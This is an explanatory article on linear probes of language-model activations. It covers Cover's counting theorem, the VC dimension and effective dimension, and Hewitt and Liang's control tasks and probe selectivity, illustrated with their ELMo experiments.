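# Probe selectivity, control tasks and shattering dimensionality in high-dimensional activations

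## Linear probes and the problem of separating almost anything

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as the tense of a sentence, from the internal activations of a neural network. Probes are among the most common tools for studying what language models have learned, and researchers usually conclude that a network encodes a property if a probe predicts it accurately. But when activations have many dimensions, a probe can reach high training accuracy even on random labels. Suppose an experimenter runs 1,000 sentences through Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, records one activation of 4,096 numbers for each, and labels each sentence by tossing a coin. A linear probe can fit these labels with 100% training accuracy.

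The probe fits the labels perfectly because it has more adjustable numbers than there are labels. It has 4,097, one weight per coordinate plus an offset, and the labels impose only 1,000 linear equations on them. As long as the activations are linearly independent, as those of different sentences ordinarily are, the equations have a solution for any sequence of coin tosses. A theorem from the 1960s counts how many labelings a linear probe can still separate once the points outnumber the dimensions.

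### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model first turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a vector of numbers. Most current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position.

Each layer of a transformer contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both modules add their output to the existing vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, shows that, leaving normalisation aside, the vector after any layer equals the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all attention modules and perceptrons up to that point. This running total is called the residual stream.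 Because layers add to it, information written early can remain in the stream long after the network has stopped using it. The stream's individual coordinates have no special status, so a feature may lie along any direction, and a probe has to search all 4,096 coordinates together.

Experimenters often use the residual stream at the last token as the single vector for a sentence, because in models that process text from left to right, only that position can draw on the whole sentence.

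### Training a probe and testing it

Given an activation h, the probe computes a score:

w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b

The probe predicts one label when the score is above zero and the other when it is below. The points with a score of zero form a hyperplane, a flat boundary that cuts the space in two. The weights w set the boundary's orientation, and the offset b sets its position.

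The usual way to find w and b is logistic regression, which converts the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b to minimize the average of −log(probability of the correct label). Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted the multi-class version of this classifier to every layer of image-recognition networks while keeping the networks frozen. They pointed out that the training problem is convex, so the procedure cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system.

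Once logistic regression finds a hyperplane that puts every sentence on the correct side for its coin-toss label, each doubling of w and b makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss, so the weights can grow without limit. Experimenters commonly add a penalty on the size of w to stop this. The penalty is one of several settings that affect how readily a probe memorises its training labels.

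Accuracy on the training sentences is therefore poor evidence of anything in a space this large, so researchers report held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on examples not used in training. To test the coin-toss probe, the experimenter could toss the coin again for each of 200 new sentences. The probe would get about 50% of them right, give or take seven percentage points, because the old tosses don't predict the new ones. Alain and Bengio already preferred held-out measurements, and they worried about very wide layers, such as the first layers of the image classifier Inception v3, which have a few million features each. They warned that if a probe merely overfits on such a layer, its measurements are "entirely meaningless", and they suggested fitting probes on a random subset of the features or on pooled ones.

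Testing on held-out data exposes a probe that has memorized independent random labels. The test is much less effective when labels are arbitrary but consistent. Suppose a probe is trained to distinguish past from present tense and classifies 95% of new sentences correctly. Most of the verb forms in those sentences, such as "walked" and "went", also occurred in training. If the verb form can be read from the activation, the probe can learn from its labels which forms count as past, even if the network has no category of past tense. An experimenter could check for this by tossing a coin once for each verb form and giving every sentence with that form the same label. If a probe trained on these labels also predicts them on new sentences, it has memorized the labels of individual verb forms. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned this idea into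 a standard comparison called the control task, which gives each type of input a random label and keeps it fixed.

### Samples, conditions and dichotomies

Tossing a coin for each sentence assigns random labels to samples, whereas tossing one for each verb form assigns them to conditions. A sample is a single recorded activation, and a condition is a type of input for which the experimenter has many samples. In neuroscience, samples of the same condition differ partly because neurons respond a little differently on every trial. A language model can give the same activation each time it processes the same sentence, so the variation within a condition comes from whatever else differs between the sentences.

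The 1,000 sentences could, for instance, combine two tenses (past or present), two languages (English or French) and two subject numbers (singular or plural). That makes eight conditions of 125 sentences, and each condition is a cloud of 125 points in the 4,096-dimensional space. Linguists make an equivalent distinction between a word type, which is the word in the abstract, and a word token, which is one occurrence of it in a text. In a probing experiment on words, the types are the conditions and the tokens are the samples.

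A dichotomy divides a set of points or conditions into two groups, and it is balanced when the groups are equal in size. The 1,000 samples have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ dichotomies, a number with 302 digits. The eight conditions have 2⁸ = 256 dichotomies, of which 70 are balanced, or 35 if the order of the groups does not matter. Three of those 35 correspond to the variables of the design. Others have no name in grammar, such as the one that groups past-tense English with present-tense French and puts the remaining sentences in the other group.

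Held-out accuracy is still meaningful for a dichotomy of conditions that matches no named concept. The label depends only on the condition, so a new French sentence in the present tense has a definite label for the probe to predict. If each sample is labeled at random instead, a new sentence has no label until one is drawn for it. High held-out accuracy therefore shows that the labels were not assigned arbitrarily to individual examples, but it leaves open whether the grouping plays any role in the network's computation.

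### Decodable, represented, used

An experimenter with a tense probe at 95% held-out accuracy might conclude any of the following:

- Tense is linearly decodable from the activations: a hyperplane sorts past from present, in new sentences as well as old ones.
- The network represents tense as such: its activations contain something that stands for tense, beyond the ingredients from which a person with labels could assemble it.
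- The network uses that information: its outputs depend on it.

Published work has not always distinguished these. The critical review *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) found that researchers had taken good probe accuracy as a sign of a representation's "quality", "readability" or "extractability", and sometimes as evidence of how the network produces its behaviour, often without defining the terms.

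High held-out accuracy is direct evidence only that a property can be decoded from the activations, and even that conclusion is conditional. John Hewitt explains the conditions in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post on his work with Percy Liang. The broad hypothesis, that a network has developed a notion of some property and encodes it to do its job better, is hard to test. A probing experiment instead tests whether a particular family of functions, trained in a particular way on a particular dataset, can use features of the activations to predict the property on held-out examples better than it can from a baseline representation. The result may change with the dataset or the family of functions.

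Decodability also depends more on the format of information than on its amount. No layer can contain more information about a sentence's tense than the sentence itself, since everything in the layer comes from the input. Alain and Bengio compared a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file in hexadecimal. Both contain the same information, but only the photograph would help a person in time to run away. A linear probe tests whether the network has put a property into a form that one hyperplane can separate, so low accuracy is weak evidence that the information is missing.

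Inferring that a network represents a property because a probe can decode it requires a further premise. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) gives a strong version, that a model represents a property if and only if probes can consistently predict it from the model's activations. This premise is hard to reconcile with labels assigned by tossing a coin once per verb form. If a probe can predict those labels on new sentences, the premise implies that the network represents a division of verbs that the experimenter invented after training. Hewitt's post makes a similar point about cameras. An engineer can train a classifier to recognise objects in a camera's images, but nobody concludes that the camera has learned to recognise objects. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the objection that "correlations are cheap". Such correlations may be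 especially easy to find in networks that rely on superposition, which store more features than they have dimensions by using nearly orthogonal directions, because the same geometry can make many unintended groupings readable.

Philosophers have proposed further requirements for representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, requires that the activations carry information about the property, that the system use that information to perform its task, and that the activations could in principle misrepresent the property for some input. Under the third criterion, a past-tense sentence on the present-tense side of the hyperplane might show that the network got the tense wrong, whereas someone interested only in decodability would count it as the probe's error. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps the information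 requirement but drops the one about error. He requires that the system can exploit the information, that exploiting it enables behaviour that is robust to small changes of circumstance, and that the internal state helps cause that behaviour. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A driver navigating by the map exploits only the information about streets, so for Yetman the map represents the streets but not the ink.

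Both accounts make use a part of representation, so under neither is high probe accuracy enough to show that a network represents a property. Experimenters can still usefully treat representation and use as separate claims, because the evidence for them comes from different experiments. A comparison with arbitrary labels can show that a property stands out from meaningless groupings, but not what later layers do with it. Belinkov attributes this limitation to the probing procedure, in which the experimenter trains the network once and then uses it only to produce vectors for training the probe. The network's original task plays no part in that second step. Barez and colleagues add that a layer can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Evidence of use has to come from intervention, such as removing the probe's direction from the activations and observing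 whether the model's output changes.

### Two traditions and two meanings of selectivity

Two groups of researchers responded to the ease of linear separation in opposite ways. In language research, perhaps the earliest probing studies, by Belinkov's account, appeared in 2015 and tested what word vectors contain about grammar and meaning. Within a few years, probes were predicting many linguistic properties with high accuracy. Starting with Hewitt and Liang in 2019, researchers treated the probe's own capacity as a confound that experiments have to control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) continues this practice by comparing its probes with control probes that have the same architecture but are trained on modified labels.

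From 2013 onwards, neuroscientists treated the same ease of separation as a computational advantage and began to measure it. Their data came from animals performing a task, with each recorded neuron's firing rate as one coordinate. A downstream neuron that weights its inputs and fires above a threshold is, to a first approximation, a linear classifier. The more dichotomies of the task conditions a hyperplane can separate, the more different responses such a neuron could produce by changing only its weights. Shattering dimensionality measures how many of those dichotomies a linear decoder can separate, and later work applied it to artificial networks as well.

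"Selectivity" has unrelated meanings in neuroscience and language research. In neuroscience, a neuron is selective for a variable if its response changes with that variable, and it has mixed selectivity if it responds to a combination of variables. Mixed selectivity is nonlinear when the response is not just a sum of separate responses to each variable. In language research, selectivity (here called "probe selectivity") is probing accuracy on the real task minus probing accuracy on the control task. The two can move in opposite directions, because diverse nonlinear mixed selectivity in a population of neurons makes arbitrary groupings of conditions easier to decode, which tends to raise accuracy on a control task and so lower probe selectivity.

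## How many labelings a hyperplane can separate

A linear probe can fit coin-toss labels for 1,000 sentences because 1,000 points are few in a space of 4,096 dimensions. With enough points, a probe can no longer fit every labeling, which is easiest to see in a plane. Three points that do not lie on one line have 2³ = 8 labelings, and a straight line can separate all of them. Four points, no three of them on a line, have 16 labelings, and a line can separate only 14, however the points are arranged. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two failures are the XOR labelings, in which opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, the failures are the two labelings that give the inner point a different label from the rest.

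Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, used a theorem from classical geometry to extend this count to any number of points and dimensions. For N points in general position in d dimensions, the number of labelings that a hyperplane with an offset can separate is

L(N, d) = 2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

out of 2^N, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n, and is zero when i exceeds n. General position means that no three points lie on one line, no four on one plane, and so on up to no d+1 on one hyperplane. The geometric theorem is much older than its use in pattern recognition. Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, credit Steiner with the cases of two and three dimensions, in 1826, and Schläfli with the general one.

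### Adding one point at a time

The formula follows from working out how the count changes when one point is added to a set of N. Cover (1964) gave a proof along these lines in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, and Orhan (2014) gives a particularly plain version in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*. Both proofs consider only hyperplanes through the origin. Allowing an offset is equivalent to adding a coordinate that equals 1 for every point, so the same argument applies with d+1 in place of d.

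1. Take any labeling of the N old points that some hyperplane separates. Usually many slightly different hyperplanes separate it.
2. Suppose one of these hyperplanes passes through the new point. A tiny shift then puts the new point on either side without disturbing the old ones, so the old labeling extends to two separable labelings of N+1 points.
3. Suppose none of them does. The new point must then be on the same side of all of them, because one can move any separating hyperplane continuously into any other, and a change of side would mean crossing the point on the way. The old labeling extends in only one way.
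4. The new total is therefore L(N, d) plus the number of old labelings that a hyperplane through the new point can separate. Fixing one point of the hyperplane removes one degree of freedom, which makes that number the same as for N points in d−1 dimensions.

This gives the recursion L(N+1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d−1). The base cases are L(1, d) = 2, because a single point can take either label, and L(N, 0) = 2, because in zero dimensions all points coincide and must share a label. Each remaining entry in the table below is the sum of the entry to its left and the entry directly above that one.

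| Number of points N | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable, d = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Separable, d = 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Separable, d = 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 22 | 32 | 44 | 58 |
| Separable, d = 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 30 | 52 | 84 | 128 |
| All labelings | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |

For eight points in three dimensions, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 7 + 21 + 35) = 128, which matches the table and is half of the 256 possible labelings.

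### A threshold that sharpens with dimension

The share of labelings that a hyperplane can separate, L(N, d)/2^N, equals the probability of getting at most d heads in N−1 tosses of a fair coin, because C(N−1, i) is the number of ways to get exactly i heads.

If N is at most d+1, there are at most d tosses, which cannot produce more than d heads, so every labeling is separable. If N = 2(d+1), there are 2d+1 tosses. Getting at most d heads is then as likely as getting at most d tails, and exactly one of these must happen, so exactly half of the labelings are separable. For activations of 4,096 numbers, every labeling is separable up to 4,097 points, and half are separable at 8,194. Cover proposed N = 2(d+1), or two points per adjustable weight, as the natural capacity of a linear classifier.

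The share falls from nearly one to nearly zero around this halfway point, and the fall becomes steeper as d grows. This is because the expected number of heads is half the number of tosses, while the standard deviation is only half the square root of the number of tosses, so chance deviations are relatively smaller in longer runs. In three dimensions the fall is gradual. A hyperplane can separate 81% of the labelings of six points, 50% for eight and 25% for ten. In 4,096 dimensions, the Gaussian approximation in Orhan's note gives about 98.5% for 8,000 points and about 1.2% for 8,400. Chvátal, Goldsmith and Yang (2016) state in *McCulloch-Pitts brains and pseudorandom functions* that, for any fixed margin ε, the inseparable share below (2−ε)d points and the separable share above (2+ε)d points both shrink exponentially with d.

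Adding dimensions does not increase the share of labelings a hyperplane can separate if the number of points grows faster than the number of dimensions. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) notes that the share of Boolean functions a hyperplane can realize shrinks as variables are added. Ten yes-or-no variables give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 input combinations to label in ten dimensions, far more than the 22 points in general position at which a hyperplane can separate half of all labelings.

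Capacity grows with more flexible classifiers. Cover showed that the same count applies to any family of surfaces, including curved ones, whose equation is linear in its adjustable weights. A quadratic probe on 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million weights, counting the offset, so its capacity is about 16.8 million points.

Above the threshold, a perfect fit on the training data becomes informative. With 10,000 sentences and 4,096 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate fewer than one in 10⁷⁰ of the possible labelings. An experimenter whose probe fits all 10,000 labels can therefore rule out that the labels were assigned by independent coin tosses, even before testing the probe on new sentences.

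Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) relied on this kind of evidence in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*. They ran scientific abstracts on six topics through 11 models and checked whether a hyperplane could completely separate the activations for each of the 15 pairs of topics. They left out economics and quantitative finance, which had fewer than 4,000 abstracts each, because they considered such small sets "trivially linearly separable" in the wider models. Cover's limit applies to the total number of points in both groups, so the risk of trivial separation was greatest when comparing these two topics with each other, as their combined total would have been below the limit of 8,194. Each pair they kept had over 31,000 abstracts, far beyond the capacity of even their widest model, which has 5,120 dimensions.

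In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, all 15 pairs were separable. In the two smallest versions of GPT-2, with 768 and 1,024 dimensions, none was, although the average accuracy in their best layers was about 97%. Saglam and colleagues attribute the improvement with size to wider spaces being better suited to complex semantic structure. The extra dimensions may instead make it possible for a hyperplane to put the last few misplaced abstracts on the correct side, and the separability test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A masking experiment gives better evidence that the topics affect how the activations are arranged. When the researchers masked 10% of the keywords, computer science and electrical engineering were no longer separable, while the other pairs remained highly separable until 50–60% were masked. The numbers of points and dimensions stayed the same, so the change must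 have come from the arrangement of the activations.

### Which dimension counts

The d in Cover's formula is the number of dimensions the points span, which may be smaller than the number of coordinates. If all activations lie in a flat subspace of r dimensions, a hyperplane in the full space can divide them only in ways that a hyperplane within the subspace could. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove a matching result in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, showing that mapping points into a larger space by a one-to-one linear map and a shift leaves their separability unchanged. If the activations spanned only 30 of the 4,096 dimensions, the limits would therefore be 31 and 62 points, and a probe would have almost no chance of fitting coin-toss labels for 1,000 sentences.

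When researchers report that activations occupy few dimensions, they usually mean that a few dimensions contain most of the variance. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) found that in six language models with about 5,000 dimensions, 30 principal components, the orthogonal directions along which the data vary most, accounted for 40–90% of the variance. Saglam and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the components often carried nearly all the variance, but every direction carried some. Such activations still span the whole space. A probe can use a direction with very little variance by giving it a large weight, so low-variance directions count in full toward Cover's limit.

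The participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², is a common measure of how evenly variance is spread, where each λ is the variance along one principal component. It equals 1 if a single direction holds all the variance and d if all d directions have equal variance. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, measured a participation ratio of 1.4 in the final layer of GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions. Two directions carried 90% of the variance, but removing the variation along them did not harm the model's predictions. Keeping only the top 32 components raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 29 to 269. Across six models, next-token prediction needed 70–90% of the dimensions to stay within 5% of normal perplexity. A low participation ratio is therefore a poor indicator of what the model uses and of how many random labels a probe can fit.

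Intrinsic dimension is a separate measure, the number of coordinates needed to describe the possibly curved surface on which the data lie. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports intrinsic dimensions of about 5 to 38 in models with 768 to 4,096 dimensions. A curved surface can span many more dimensions than its intrinsic dimension. For example, the curve (t, t², t³, …, t^d) has an intrinsic dimension of one, but any distinct points on it are in general position in d dimensions, so a hyperplane can separate the full number of labelings given by Cover's formula.

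The number of samples also limits any estimate of dimensionality. As *Intention Collapse* (2026) points out, N samples can vary in at most N−1 dimensions, however many coordinates they have. A probe can still fit random labels within this limit. If 1,000 points span 999 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate every labeling of them, and 1,000 is the largest number of points for which this is possible in 999 dimensions.

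The relevant effective dimension therefore depends on how the experimenter trains the probe. It is the dimension of the activations' full span if the weights are not penalized and numerical precision is high enough. A weight penalty limits the probe's use of low-variance directions, so the effective dimension falls somewhere between that of the full span and the small number of directions that dominate the variance.

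### Coincidences, noise and margins

Real activations may also violate general position, which can only reduce the count. Chvátal, Goldsmith and Yang prove in *Brains and pseudorandom generators* that Cover's formula is an upper bound for any set of points. If three points lie on a line, no hyperplane can separate the middle one from the outer two, so only six of their eight labelings are separable. The eight corners of a cube also have fewer separable labelings than the 128 given by Cover's formula, because each face has four corners in the same plane. If a language model gives two identical sentences the same activation, no probe can assign them different labels.

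Even a little random noise removes such exact coincidences. Cover and Efron note that points drawn independently from a continuous distribution are in general position with probability one, so the noise restores the full count. But the restored labelings may be separable only by a very small margin, and Cover's formula counts them the same as any others.

The margin is the distance from a separating hyperplane to the nearest data point. If w and b are scaled so that the nearest points have scores of +1 and −1, the margin is 1/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. A support vector machine is a classifier that looks for the hyperplane with the widest margin. Saglam and colleagues used one with a very large penalty on errors, so that it would accept almost any margin in order to classify every abstract correctly. Their test therefore shows whether a separating hyperplane exists but doesn't measure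 how wide the margin could be.

Random labels generally force a small margin. Suppose 1,000 activations of length 1 are mutually perpendicular, and half of them, chosen at random, get each label. If we use the activations as coordinate axes, each of the 1,000 weights in w must have size at least 1 to give its activation a score of at least +1 or at most −1. The smallest possible squared length of w is then 1,000, and the widest margin is 1/√1000, or about 0.03. With N such points the widest margin is 1/√N, which shrinks as N grows. If instead every past-tense activation lies at least 0.1 to one side of a hyperplane and every present-tense activation at least 0.1 to the other, the margin stays at least 0.1 for any number of sentences, and a squared length of 100 is enough. A penalty on the squared length of w is therefore ten times as large for the random labeling of 1,000 points as for the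 real one.

Margins also determine whether a hyperplane still separates conditions when the activations are noisy. With eight conditions of 125 sentences each, if the eight condition centers are in general position in 4,096 dimensions, each of their 256 labelings has a hyperplane that separates it. That hyperplane also separates the sentences only if every sentence is on the same side as its center. Researchers who study manifold capacity count whole clouds of points like these instead of single points.

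### The connection with VC dimension

In learning theory, a classifier family shatters a set of points if it can produce every possible labeling of them. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set that the family can shatter. For hyperplanes in d dimensions it is d+1, or 4,097 for Llama 3.1 8B. Chvátal and colleagues' bound shows why it cannot be larger. Hyperplanes can produce at most 2^(d+2) − 2 labelings of d+2 points, so they miss at least two. VC theory uses the VC dimension to bound the gap between training and test accuracy for any distribution of data. With fewer training points than the VC dimension, this worst-case bound gives no guarantee, but that does not imply that the probe will fail on a particular property.

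### Why a probe that can fit anything may still generalize

When d exceeds N, the training labels alone do not determine how a probe should classify a new point. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if some hyperplanes that fit the training labels put it on one side and others put it on the other. By the lemma behind the recursion, a new point is ambiguous for exactly those labelings that a hyperplane through it can separate. The probability of ambiguity, averaged over all separable labelings, is therefore L(N, d−1)/L(N, d). This probability is 1 when N is at most d, stays close to 1 until N is about 2d, and then falls slowly, roughly as 1/(N/d − 1). In 4,096 dimensions, reducing it to 10% would take about 45,000 training points.

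This result applies to randomly assigned labels. For real properties, it matters that examples of the same class tend to cluster and that training procedures tend to place the hyperplane midway between the classes. Cover explicitly left out both. Some hyperplanes that fit the labels of 1,000 sentences would misclassify almost any new sentence, but training does not choose at random among the hyperplanes that fit.

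As a simplified case, suppose each activation is the sum of a small tense component, +0.05 for past and −0.05 for present along one fixed direction, and a noise vector of length 1 that points in a random direction of the 4,096-dimensional space. Tense then accounts for only about 0.25% of the activation's squared length. Let the probe's weight vector w be half the difference between the average past-tense and present-tense activations. Averaging preserves the tense component, since it is the same in every sentence of a class, but the noise vectors largely cancel, leaving a remainder of length about 1/√N in w.

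For a new sentence, the tense component contributes 0.05² = 0.0025 to the score in the correct direction. The new noise vector is nearly perpendicular to w, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space usually are, so it shifts the score by only about ‖w‖/64, where 64 is the square root of 4,096. Held-out accuracy is about 76% with 20 training sentences, 92% with 100 and 99.6% with 1,000. In all three cases, a hyperplane could also have fitted coin-toss labels perfectly, but its held-out accuracy would have been 50%.

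Adding samples here reduces the noise left in w, even though the number of samples never comes close to the number of dimensions. Regularization selects the hyperplane. With balanced classes and a very strong penalty, logistic regression finds nearly the direction between the class averages. On separable data, logistic regression approaches the widest-margin hyperplane as the penalty approaches zero. A strong penalty also favors directions of high variance, so it can miss a property that the network stores in a direction of low variance. Quemy's results for GPT-2 suggest that this is a realistic concern.

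The simplified case assumes that everything except tense is independent noise. In real sentences the same verb forms recur, so a probe could memorize a label for each form. Neither a wide margin nor a larger sample of the same verbs would reveal this.

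## Control tasks and probe selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's control task measures how easily a probe can memorize a label for each word. If a probe does well on the control task, its accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence that the network's activations are organized by grammar.

### How to build a control task

Hewitt and Liang developed the method mainly for part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads the activation at each word and predicts one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun" or "past-tense verb". The control task has the same 45 possible outputs. An experimenter builds it as follows:

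1. List every word type v in the corpus.
2. For each v, draw one output C(v) at random, independently of all other types. Draw common tags more often than rare ones, in proportion to their frequency in the corpus, so that the control labels are distributed roughly like the real ones.
3. Give every token of v the label C(v), whatever its context, in both the training and the test data.
4. Train a new probe with the same architecture and settings on these labels, and measure its accuracy on the test data.

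Hewitt and Liang illustrate the result with two short sentences, writing the control labels as numbers from 1 to 45:

| First sentence | The | cat | ran | quickly | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | determiner | noun | past-tense verb | adverb | final punctuation |
| Control label | 10 | 37 | 10 | 15 | 3 |

| Second sentence | The | dog | ran | after | ! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | determiner | noun | past-tense verb | preposition | final punctuation |
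| Control label | 10 | 15 | 10 | 42 | 42 |

"The" and "ran" keep the label 10 in both sentences. "Cat" and "dog" are both nouns but have different control labels, and "dog" shares its label with the adverb "quickly". Grammar doesn't determine these labels, so to label "dog" correctly, a probe must recognize the word from its activation and have learned in training that "dog" goes with 15.

Hewitt and Liang require a control task to have two properties, structure and randomness. Structure means that the label is a fixed function of the word type, so what a probe learns in training still applies to new sentences. Label shuffling lacks this property because it gives each token its own random label. Randomness means that the network cannot have learned the labels during its own training, because the experimenter draws them afterwards. The construction is still in use, and *Designing and Contextualising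 Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes a control task for the part-of-speech dataset MasakhaPOS that maps each unique word to a random tag.

### Selectivity and the ceiling on control accuracy

Probe selectivity is a probe's accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on control labels. A probe that gets 97.2% of real tags and 71.2% of control labels right has a selectivity of 26.0 percentage points. Hewitt and Liang consider a probe good if it has high accuracy on real tags and low accuracy on control labels.

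Label frequencies matter because a probe can gain some accuracy without reading the activations, by always predicting the most common label. If the two tasks have the same label distribution, this gain cancels in the subtraction. Hewitt and Liang say the exact distribution isn't crucial, but a mismatch can shift the result by several points. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, built a control task in which always guessing the most common label gave 6.58% accuracy, compared with 12.58% on the real task. A probe that had learned nothing else would therefore have a selectivity of 6 points.

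A probe can do no better than chance on word types absent from its training data, because each type's control label is independent of all the others. The ceiling on control accuracy is therefore the share of test tokens whose type occurs in the training data, plus chance accuracy on the rest. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a lookup table with no learned parameters achieves the best possible score. It returns the label a word had in training, or the most common label if the word is new. If 97% of test tokens belong to types seen in training and the most common label covers 13% of the others, the table's accuracy is 97% + 0.13 × 3%, or about 97.4%.

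The ceiling complicates comparisons between datasets. When the training corpus is small, more of the test words are unseen, which lowers the probe's control accuracy. The probe's selectivity may then be higher than with a large corpus, even if it memorizes its training words just as easily.

### A control task for sentence structure

Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for dependency edge prediction. In a dependency tree, every word except the root attaches to a parent, which is usually the word it modifies or completes. One of their example sentences is "The Ways and Means Committee will hold a hearing on the bill next Tuesday." Here "Committee" attaches to "hold", and "bill" attaches to "on". The probe must predict the position of each word's parent.

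The possible answers now depend on the length of the sentence. A fixed position would not work as a control label, since a word labeled 12 would have no valid answer in a sentence of eight words. Hewitt and Liang instead draw one of three rules for each word type, with equal probability:

- attach to itself,
- attach to the first token of the sentence, or
- attach to the last token.

In the example, "Committee" attaches to itself, "Means" to the first token and "bill" to the final full stop. The resulting edges don't form a tree, but this doesn't affect the evaluation, which scores each prediction separately.

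These rules produce a different label distribution from the real task. Always choosing the last token would be right for roughly a third of word types in the control task, whereas no word attaches to the last token in the real tree of this sentence. The difference between real and control accuracy may therefore partly come from the label distributions, which makes selectivity harder to interpret here than for part-of-speech tagging.

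### The experiment on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang applied both tasks to ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers instead of a transformer. They trained their probes on activations from its first layer, using 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus with hand-annotated grammar. They compared linear probes with multi-layer perceptrons, which pass the activation through one or two hidden layers and can separate classes with curved boundaries. The default perceptron had 1,000 units in each hidden layer.

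For dependency edges, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one. To find the parent of word i, it gives each candidate word j the score hⱼ·(Ahᵢ), where A is a matrix of learned weights, and picks the word with the highest score. The table gives percentages, with selectivity in percentage points.

| Task and probe | Setting | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
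| | dropout 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| | rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| | dropout 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| | dropout 0.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| | weight decay 0.01 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Dependency edges, one hidden layer | default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
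| | dropout 0.4 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| | weight decay 0.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the default perceptron was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but 21.6 points more accurate on the control task. Hewitt and Liang suggest that its small advantage on the real task may come from its greater capacity and not from anything further in ELMo's activations. On dependency edges, the perceptron was even slightly better at predicting random rules than real parents. It also beat the bilinear probe on the real task by 3.3 points, which Hewitt and Liang take as a sign that some syntactic information is out of reach of a bilinear function. (Their discussion gives the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but in their table of results that figure belongs to the probe with dropout.)

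Even the linear probe predicted 71.2% of the control labels. It probably fell short of the ceiling because the training sentences contain tens of thousands of word types, while an ELMo layer has 1,024 dimensions. By Cover's count, a hyperplane has almost no chance of separating a random division of all those types. The probe probably still did this well because a small number of words make up most of any text, so memorizing labels for the one or two thousand most common types is enough to get most tokens right.

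### Making a probe more selective

Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of limiting a probe's complexity, counting limits on rank and hidden-layer size separately. Four of them raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy on the real task, but none did so over a broad range of settings.

**Rank and hidden-layer size.** A linear probe for 45 tags multiplies the activation by a matrix with 45 rows. Limiting the rank of this matrix to 10 makes the probe compress each activation to 10 numbers before predicting a tag. This lowered real accuracy by 0.2 points and control accuracy by 7.2 points. Control accuracy was still 64%, perhaps because the probe learns its 10 directions during training and can fit them to random labels as well as to real ones. Reducing the perceptron's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered control accuracy more, by 12.2 points.

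Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked especially well for dependency edges. It raised the selectivity of the perceptron with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2, but lowered its accuracy on the real task by 1.8 points. The right strength was hard to guess in advance.

Hewitt and Liang also trained probes on only 4,000 or 400 sentences, reasoning that a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of arbitrary labels. This worked for part-of-speech tagging but considerably reduced real accuracy on dependency edges. The gain in selectivity is hard to interpret, because a probe trained on 400 sentences has never seen many of the test words, so its control accuracy would drop even if it memorized every word it saw.

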